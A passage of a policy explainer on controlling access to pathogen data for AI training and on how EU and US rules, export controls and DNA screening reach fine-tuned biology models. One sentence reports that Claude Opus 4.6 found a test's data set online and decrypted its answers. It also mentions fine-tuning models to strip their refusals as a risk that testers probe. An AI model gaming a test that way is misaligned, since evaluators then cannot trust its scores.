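| BDL-2 | People with a verified identity | The same, plus physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | People with approval for a particular use | The same, plus a secure computing environment and decoy data that exposes intruders |
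| BDL-4 | People who have passed screening beforehand | The same, plus facial recognition and tighter tracking of the data's history |

The names are based on those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the scales are separate, so work in a high-containment laboratory would not automatically produce high-level data.

Pannu guesses that about 99 per cent of biological data would stay at BDL-0, and that perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer produce data that would fall in the top two levels. Nobody keeps a count, and it is especially hard to see what private companies produce. The burden on some scientists could still be heavy, since a virologist may need the other 1 per cent every day.

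Data at the upper levels would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where researchers run their code and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way with health records, but it has not had to support large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

Some of the other safeguards are unfinished. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that hidden marks may not survive editing, and that alerts for unusual behaviour produce false alarms unless the system has a baseline of normal use to compare against. They also say it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden from researchers throughout their work with it.

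The rules would cover only new data. They would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics, would write them.

If the controls worked, developers could also publish the weights of filtered models with less worry that strangers would retrain them.

### How a laboratory would use the system

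Suppose a university laboratory studies a virus that puts coloured stripes on tulip petals. The laboratory plans to sequence the virus from 500 plants and match each sequence to a photograph of that plant's flower.

Before collecting any data, the head of the laboratory would classify the project, ideally with a simple online tool from the Board. They might enter which family of viruses the project covers, which traits the laboratory will measure and how much data it will collect. The head would propose BDL-0, and a university committee would have to review that choice by a guaranteed deadline. (The Board would review more worrying types of experiment itself.) The committee would choose BDL-1, because the draft of that level is broad enough to include plant viruses.

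The laboratory can appeal to an independent body. It might argue that a model can't learn anything about human disease from data on striped petals, and that 500 samples are too few to matter. The Board could also narrow the definition at one of its regular reviews, which would settle the question for every flower laboratory.

If the appeal fails, the consequences are mild. The laboratory puts its data in a repository that requires an account. A Dutch bulb grower, for example, can still download the files after registering and stating a purpose. The repository keeps a record, and an attempt to copy the whole archive from an unexpected country would set off an alert.

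Under BDL-3, the grower would need approval for a specific project and would have to run the analysis inside the secure environment. The grower could probably take out a chart showing which strains produce stripes, but not the raw sequences. If the grower trained an AI model there, its weights might have to stay too, because Bloomfield and colleagues want to bar the export of models trained on high-hazard data. For a company that planned to sell the model, this would be the most expensive rule in the system.

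How smoothly this went would depend on how clear the rules were. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that committees can interpret differently. But their own draft uses the same phrase to define all four restricted levels. They expect the Board to replace it with objective rules about virus families, traits and quantities. Writing those rules would be most of the work, and until someone writes them, the tulip laboratory can't predict what its committee will decide.

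### The COVID-19 objection

A researcher in China published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020 without asking the government for permission. Within weeks, laboratories around the world began studying how the virus worked, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that much of this research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

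Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and want policymakers to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The blog post argues in reply that nobody knew in January 2020 how far the virus would spread. An expert panel would have had to decide with very little information, and it might not have met yet.

A week lost at the start of vaccine development can delay the first injection by a week, because design, testing, approval and distribution mostly follow one another. This is true even though, as Pannu notes, designing the vaccine took very little time compared with the later steps. The designers also relied on years of research into the earlier SARS virus to know which part of the new virus to target. Most of that research was done when there was no emergency, so an outbreak exception would not have covered it. Specialists would presumably already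 have had approval to use the data, but scientists who joined in 2020 would have had to apply.

An automatic exception would solve most of this problem. Restrictions could lapse as soon as health authorities report a new human pathogen, unless the Board restores them. The drawback is that nobody can take the data back when the outbreak ends, and by then people will know that the pathogen can spread. The exception is probably still worthwhile, since tests and vaccines depend on the same data.

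### Public data and other countries

A lot of sensitive data is already online, and the proposal would leave it there. People could still fine-tune a filtered model on that data, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out.

The answer is that future data may matter more. Suppose the amount of relevant data doubles every two years. After $t$ years, the share of it collected since the rules began is

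$$1 - 2^{-t/2}$$

or half after two years, three-quarters after four and 94 per cent after eight. A rule that left every existing file alone could therefore cover most of the data fairly soon. This counts quantity, however, and the older data may be enough to teach a model something dangerous. If it is, restricting the rest would add little protection.

Pannu also argues that even minor barriers would help, because by default anyone can now download data anonymously. Such barriers would probably stop some casual users, but they may do less against AI agents that can search for data and work around obstacles. Data on an obscure laboratory website is unlikely to stay hidden for long. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, mentioned an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a test question, had found the test's data set online and worked out how to decrypt the answers.

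Other countries are a harder problem, because a single public copy anywhere defeats the controls everywhere else. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biology laboratories adopts similar rules. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss a reason for the United States to start anyway, which is that most of the data in the upper levels comes from American laboratories. American rules would therefore have a large effect at first, but a smaller one as other countries expand their research.

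Pannu expects governments to see a common interest in keeping pandemic viruses away from terrorists, and thinks China has as much reason to do so as the United States. Such a virus makes a poor weapon for a state, which can't aim it and would have to vaccinate its own people first without anyone noticing. This is a good argument about motives, but governments that share a fear can still disagree about who controls the data. A country whose scientists had to ask an American committee for access might prefer to build an open collection of its own.

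### Delay and expense

Scientists have reason to expect delays because they already deal with a similar system for human genetic data. Researchers must apply to use the restricted data in dbGaP, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide, that some decisions have seemed arbitrary to applicants, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. According to the National Academies, many researchers also disliked that only federal employees sat on the dbGaP committee, which reviewed every request separately, even when the same person had applied before.

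Another NIH programme, All of Us, requires less paperwork because it approves each researcher rather than each project. The researcher's institution signs a contract, and the researcher completes training, passes an exam and works on the data inside a secure system. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed up. Supporters of data controls often cite the programme as a precedent, but the National Academies doubted that it suits AI, because researchers can't use the data to train models outside the system or take out models they build inside it.

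The upper levels of the BDL system would combine the stricter parts of two existing systems. BDL-3 requires approval for each use, as dbGaP does, and keeps the work in a secure environment, as All of Us does. Guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and a board that doesn't also fund research would remove some of the worst features of the older systems. Researchers would still have to do the paperwork, and deadlines only help if the committee has enough staff to meet them.

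Someone also has to pay for the secure systems. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared system so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Pannu has said that researchers are often unhappy with the systems governments build, and would rather have universities and large research groups build their own to a government standard. Both approaches need continuing funding. In mid-2026, All of Us released data from more than 747,000 people just as its budget fell by 72 per cent, according to The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world’s largest genomics-and-health database* (2026). If a pathogen data system lost that much money, its managers would have to make scientists wait for access or vet fewer of them.

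### Does anyone know which data matters?

The National Academies' main objection is that risky data is hard to define. Researchers usually can't trace a neural network's prediction back to particular features of its training data, so they can't tell in advance which data to remove to prevent a dangerous prediction without losing a related beneficial one. A model that has learned why a vaccine virus is harmless has also learned something about what makes other viruses harmful. The committee concluded that the main option would be to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research.

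This is a strong argument against deleting data from everyone's training sets, but a weaker one against controlling access, because an approved vaccine developer could still train on all the data. Access controls would instead burden people who can't get approval and those who need to take a model out of the secure environment.

The levels rest on the assumption that a model mainly learns abilities closely related to what its training data describes. If models can infer the sensitive properties from open data or data at the lower levels, the system will need to be redrawn. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary and ask for experiments that train models with and without particular data sets. Maiwald and colleagues' later results on groups of viruses support the assumption, at least for protein models.

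Pannu argues for acting before the evidence is complete because people are bad at predicting what AI will be able to do. "We're constantly surprised," Pannu told Axios. But people who can't predict AI's abilities may also restrict the wrong data. The better argument is that a government can lift a restriction that proves mistaken, but nobody can take back data once it is published. Research delayed in the meantime is still a loss, so this argument supports a narrow restriction with an expiry date better than a broad, permanent one.

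### What governments and funders have done

More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls in general, though not these five levels, at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. In December 2025, Pannu asked Congress to have the White House science office draw up an official framework. Pannu also supported a bill for a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of access to federally funded data with tiers of control. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, proposed the idea. The bill had not become law by May 2026, according to *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a policy memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium.

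A narrower Senate bill from March 2026 would have the government's standards institute, NIST, define "AI-ready" biological data and write standards and cybersecurity frameworks for it. Qualifying federally funded data sets would have to meet the standards within two years. The tracking site congress.wiki lists no progress since the day Senator Todd Young introduced the bill.

The US government has meanwhile put a lot of money into making data easier for AI to use. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) describes federal scientific data sets as the world's largest such collection and calls for training scientific AI models on them. In July 2026, the White House said that more than 15 agencies would contribute funding, specialised data or research facilities (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for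 the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

Biology is a large part of the plan. NIH's *Bio Genesis Mission* aims to double the pace of biomedical innovation within five to ten years. HSToday's *HHS Launches AI Initiative to Advance Biomedical Research and Chronic Disease Studies* reports that federal health agencies will contribute genomic, public health and safety data. In July 2026, the Department of Energy chose 13 biotechnology projects, including one on sorghum that stays upright and others on enzymes and microbial communities. The DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) says that the resulting data and models will become part of the wider programme.

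Most of this data has nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, and the Genesis Mission has security rules. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) note in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order requires "uniform and stringent" procedures for data access and strong vetting of outside users. The order did not specify who would get access or how the vetting would work. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team* describes a governed system that tracks where data came from and checks its quality. These measures are useful against corrupted data, but they don't determine which pathogen data an outside user should be able to see.

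Judd warned in a May 2026 memo that the Genesis Mission was moving ahead without coordinated rules for its data. The memo also raises a problem that the BDL system handles poorly. Two data sets may each be harmless, but a model trained on both could infer something about a pathogen that neither contains. A committee that classifies one laboratory's data at a time would miss this risk, and linking data sets is one of the Genesis Mission's main purposes. Judd proposes that the national laboratories run a trial in which agencies keep their own data, researchers analyse sensitive data without moving it, and access becomes stricter as the risk rises.

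The same spending could also make data harder to control by making it less scarce. According to GovCon Wire, the National Science Foundation committed $380 million to 20 automated laboratory sites and up to $100 million to AI-ready data sets. If machines make experiments much cheaper, far more laboratories will be able to produce sensitive data, and the Board would have to oversee many more than a few dozen of them.

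Research funders could act without waiting for Congress. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write a first version of the rules and make compliance a condition of grants, much as it developed early protections for human research subjects before Congress acted. This would be quicker than passing a law, but it would not cover companies that take no government money, and the least is known about their laboratories.

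## What do laws and official rules require?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor any US federal law has a rule specifically for fine-tuning AI models on biology data. Existing rules apply to very large general models, a few of the people who modify them, and the DNA that laboratories order. A company can therefore have heavy legal duties for a chatbot but none for a model trained only on proteins.

### The AI Act and the largest models

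The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops a widely capable model and puts it on the EU market. Stricter duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computer chips perform. The European Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the stricter group if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

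According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models must test them (partly by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to providers that publish their models' weights. Lawmakers clearly counted biological weapons among the risks, because the AI Act's preamble refers to models that lower the barriers to developing weapons.

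A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) or by another method that it must justify to the Commission. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess and mitigate biological risk. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) notes that the code covers models that could make biological attacks either more common or more devastating.

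The Act doesn't specify a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, but the Code comes closer. Signatories agree to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. The Code also lists fine-tuning among the ways to bring out a model's full abilities in a test. If a signatory tested only a version that refuses dangerous questions and then published the model's weights, it would have trouble defending that choice. But the Code doesn't set how much fine-tuning is enough or how good the data has to be, so a weak attempt might still comply.

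The duties also continue after release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a provider's further training of its own model as part of that model's life, not as the creation of a new one. On that reading, if OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in the EU, its duties for GPT-5.5 extend to the extra biology training.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines may be rare at first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects those discussions to intensify.

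### What GovAI would change

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticised how much these rules leave to the companies. Providers use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare biology results across companies. They mostly test a model's public version and address versions for trusted users less consistently. Officials also see little of what a company does when it discovers a new biological risk.

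GovAI makes nine recommendations, and its five priorities are for providers to:

- test the biological risks of trusted-access versions
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release
- report how well their safeguards work against biological misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report uplift in a standard format

The first of these recommendations matters most for models fine-tuned on biology data. A company might release a chatbot to the public and give a few hundred laboratories a specialist model that refuses far fewer requests. Readers would learn little about the specialist model from a report on the chatbot. Linking thresholds to responses would help address METR's and Mowshowitz's complaints that the criteria are unclear. Companies can't carry out all of the recommendations alone, because some need new guidance from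 the AI Office or a revised Code.

Standard reports would be of limited use without agreement on what good safeguards are. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations for the Office, in a consortium that includes GovAI.

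### When does a person who modifies a model become its provider?

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

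Almost no fine-tuning comes near that. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens that the model trains on. If someone fine-tunes all of the same model on $d$ tokens, the share is

$$\frac{6Nd}{6ND} = \frac{d}{D}$$

Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens and a law firm fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of contracts, which is a very large filing cabinet. The firm has used

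$$\frac{10^{9}}{10^{13}} = 0.01\%$$

of the original computing. To reach a third, it would have to go through its contracts more than 3,300 times.

If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. With 100 billion parameters, the firm's run comes to

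$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 6 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is more than 5,000 times too small.

The number of parameters cancels out of the first calculation, as the Commission intended, so that the rule treats large and small models equally. The calculation also leaves out the subject of the training data, so a billion tokens of leases count the same as a billion tokens of virology. Even a run that only removed a model's refusals would be judged by its number of training tokens.

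The Commission has sensible reasons for a crude test. People fine-tune models constantly, and most people who do it couldn't run a serious biology evaluation, but computing is easy to add up. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, which is fair given how much computing developers now use for training after pretraining. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a small run as significant if it clearly made a model more dangerous. But in its FAQ, the Commission reassures developers that most fine-tuning won't make them providers.

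Regulators could instead judge a modification by how it changes the model's scores. The rule could apply only to people who publish a modified version of a model that is already near a biological capability threshold, and an official body could run the tests. This would cover a short, well-chosen course of training, which the present rule does not. But it would cost much more to administer, and testers would need agreed versions of the exams that companies now keep private.

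The Commission justifies the one-third rule, which puts duties on the modifier, by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. By the same logic, the original developer should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes. For an open-weight model with systemic risk, this is a good argument for requiring worst-case fine-tuning before release, since no one else is likely to have a duty to do it later.

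When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's programming interface, the Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the company had modified it. An important factor may be who controls the weights, and the company normally does. OpenAI or Google could therefore remain responsible for a version that a customer's data had made more dangerous.

Someone who fine-tunes a model privately and never puts it on the market isn't a provider. Criminal laws against biological weapons still apply, but no AI regulator would have reason to know about the training.

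### Do protein models count as general-purpose?

Under the Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Most biological models don't meet the second condition, whatever their size. One example the guidelines give of a model outside the rules is trained to model weather or "physical systems", which makes it worryingly similar to a protein model.

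*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) found the Act's text ambiguous when applied to ESM3, a family of protein models. The Act's preamble treats a billion parameters, a lot of data and self-supervised training as signs of generality, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. An annex also lists biological sequences among the types of data to consider when designating a model as a systemic risk. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and the guidelines interpret that term in a way that excludes ESM3.

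Hopkins suggests two ways to include such models without changing the law. The Commission could accept protein sequences as a language, or it could use an exception in the guidelines for models that fail the rough test but still perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The second is much more convincing. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and calling proteins "the language of life" doesn't give a protein model those abilities. Under the exception, the Commission could reasonably decide either way on whether designing proteins and predicting their shapes and functions count as a wide range of distinct tasks.

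Dropping the language requirement might still miss the version of ESM3 that matters most. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest ESM3, which anyone can download, took about $10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Hopkins gives roughly that figure for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters and runs only as a hosted service. The rule of thumb supports Hopkins. One pass through 771 billion tokens, the amount of data that Qureshi and colleagues report, would take

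$$6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (7.71 \times 10^{11}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

for the small model, which would have had to repeat the data about 165 times to reach the published figure. The large one would have needed a little over two passes. So the downloadable model probably falls below the computing threshold as well as failing the language test, and only the exception for broadly capable models could bring it in.

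Qureshi and colleagues prefer a quick designation of ESM3 together with new guidelines. They also consider amending the Act so that a model could count as a systemic risk without being general-purpose, which would be the most robust solution but slow. It may also lack political support, since the latest amendments, which Mayer Brown (2026) dates to July, aimed to simplify the Act and reduce its overlap with other rules.

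### Early access in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, so a company can decline to take part without breaking the law.

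Companies have had less choice than this suggests. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic the same month, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which biology tests officials run or what score would lead them to ask for a delay.

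Thirty days gives officials enough time to run question-and-answer tests and have experts probe a model, but not to run a laboratory trial like the eight-week study of novices. For an open-weight model, the testers would also need to fine-tune it themselves.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems right, because those developers can't correct a mistake after release.

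### Export controls

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The models returned on 1 July.

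The order had an immediate effect because Anthropic still held the weights. It also went beyond the usual meaning of "export", since a foreign customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the model.

With open weights, the government has to act before publication. It might require a licence to release a particular model abroad, which would include posting the weights on a public website. Khawam notes that after publication, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one possible chokepoint because building a leading model takes many of them. Fine-tuning a small biological model takes very few, so limits on chips would do little to stop it.

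Just Security points out that even a perfectly enforced export ban would not prevent domestic misuse, because the model would still be available to Americans. The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Just Security adds that open-weight developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy the openness that makes the models useful.

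American controls also don't bind a Chinese company that publishes its own model from China. The US government can still make business harder for such a company, and in July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected it to add some Chinese technology firms to its trade blacklist soon. Uren also reported that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could slow the supply of new open weights more than any American rule, because many of the most capable open-weight models come from China.

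Export controls can also hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. This could happen if a company needs a licence before showing a foreign virologist the information its model can produce about pathogens, and therefore tests the model with fewer experts or shares less of what it finds.

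### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the state law with the clearest bearing on biology. It mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, which include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a score above which a model is too dangerous to release.

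California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law counts the computing used for the original training run together with the computing used for later fine-tuning, so on one reading, a company that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold also exceeds it, however short its own run was. Under the EU's one-third rule, a short run would not have that effect. A small company would still be exempt from most of SB 53's duties because of the revenue test.

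New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Neither state's law was written with protein models in mind, and the largest ESM3 model used about a hundredth of the computing needed to reach California's threshold.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories rarely make long pieces of DNA from scratch. They order synthetic DNA from specialist companies or buy a benchtop machine that makes it. A supplier that screens its orders checks whether the sequence is one of concern and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks work the same way whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, a hosted chatbot or a fine-tuned model that no regulator knows about.

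American suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily, and the government later made screening a condition of research funding. The White House replaced its 2024 framework with a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening tools verified by NIST, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

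A funding condition binds only those who take the funding, so covering the whole market would require a law. In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the equipment to make it, to customers in the United States. Regulators would audit suppliers and test them at random. A court could order a company that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

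The bill would ease some requirements for ordinary science. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and orders that are clearly harmless could be exempt from customer checks. The Commerce Department would have to update the rules at least every two years. This seems a reasonable trade-off, because the burden would fall mainly on a limited number of suppliers rather than on everyone who uses an AI model.

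Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis has unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June open letter asking for it, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that somebody else operates, but the DNA companies would bear costs themselves.

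Congress has not passed the bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. NTI wants the sponsors to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. No comparable way to spread rules exists for AI models that people can download for free.

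### Which rules reach a small biological model?

The table compares how the rules would apply to a small model trained only on biological data. It lists the Senate bill as a proposal.

| Rule | Who has duties | What triggers them | Would it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk rules | The provider | A general-purpose model above $10^{25}$ FLOP, or designation | Only if the Commission first accepted it as general-purpose |
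| EU rule on modifiers | Someone who modifies a general-purpose model and markets it | Roughly a third of the original computing | No |
| US early-access framework | Developers who take part | Release of a top AI model | Very unlikely |
| US export controls | The exporter | A licence requirement | Possibly, before publication |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | More than $10^{26}$ FLOP | No |
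| US DNA-screening policy | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | An order for DNA or a machine that makes it | No, but it covers DNA ordered on the model's advice |
| Senate screening bill | All suppliers to US customers | The same | The same, for all customers |

A start-up that downloads a small protein model and fine-tunes it to design better enzymes for washing powder has no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and it uses far too little computing power to fall under California's rules. When it orders DNA to make the enzymes, its supplier may check the sequences and the company's identity. If the start-up later trains the same model on data about viruses, its position under the AI rules doesn't change, and the first official check might still come when it orders DNA.

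For most small models that is probably the right result, since requiring a biosecurity assessment of every washing-powder enzyme would waste a lot of people's time. The exceptions are the few models that learn something dangerous. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons, told Axios that drug companies already restrict much of their own data and tools (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Guerra is more concerned about open-source tools and data, including those from universities.

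Research funders could reach those universities fairly easily, but the US government has chosen not to for now. In July 2026, it stopped funding research that makes biological agents more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the policy as exempting "purely computational" research unless it involves an "entity of concern". A federally funded group may develop a model that designs new biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent and the work meets the policy's definition of dangerous research. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the computational work.

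Drawing the line there is reasonable because a design on a computer can't infect anyone by itself and most such research is useful. But a university can publish a model's weights long before anyone proposes an experiment with it, and other laboratories, including those without federal funding, can then use them. A funder could leave computational research as free as it is now but ask for a short risk assessment before a grant-holder publishes the weights of a model trained on sensitive data. It could use Biosecurity Data Levels as a ready-made way to decide which models need one.
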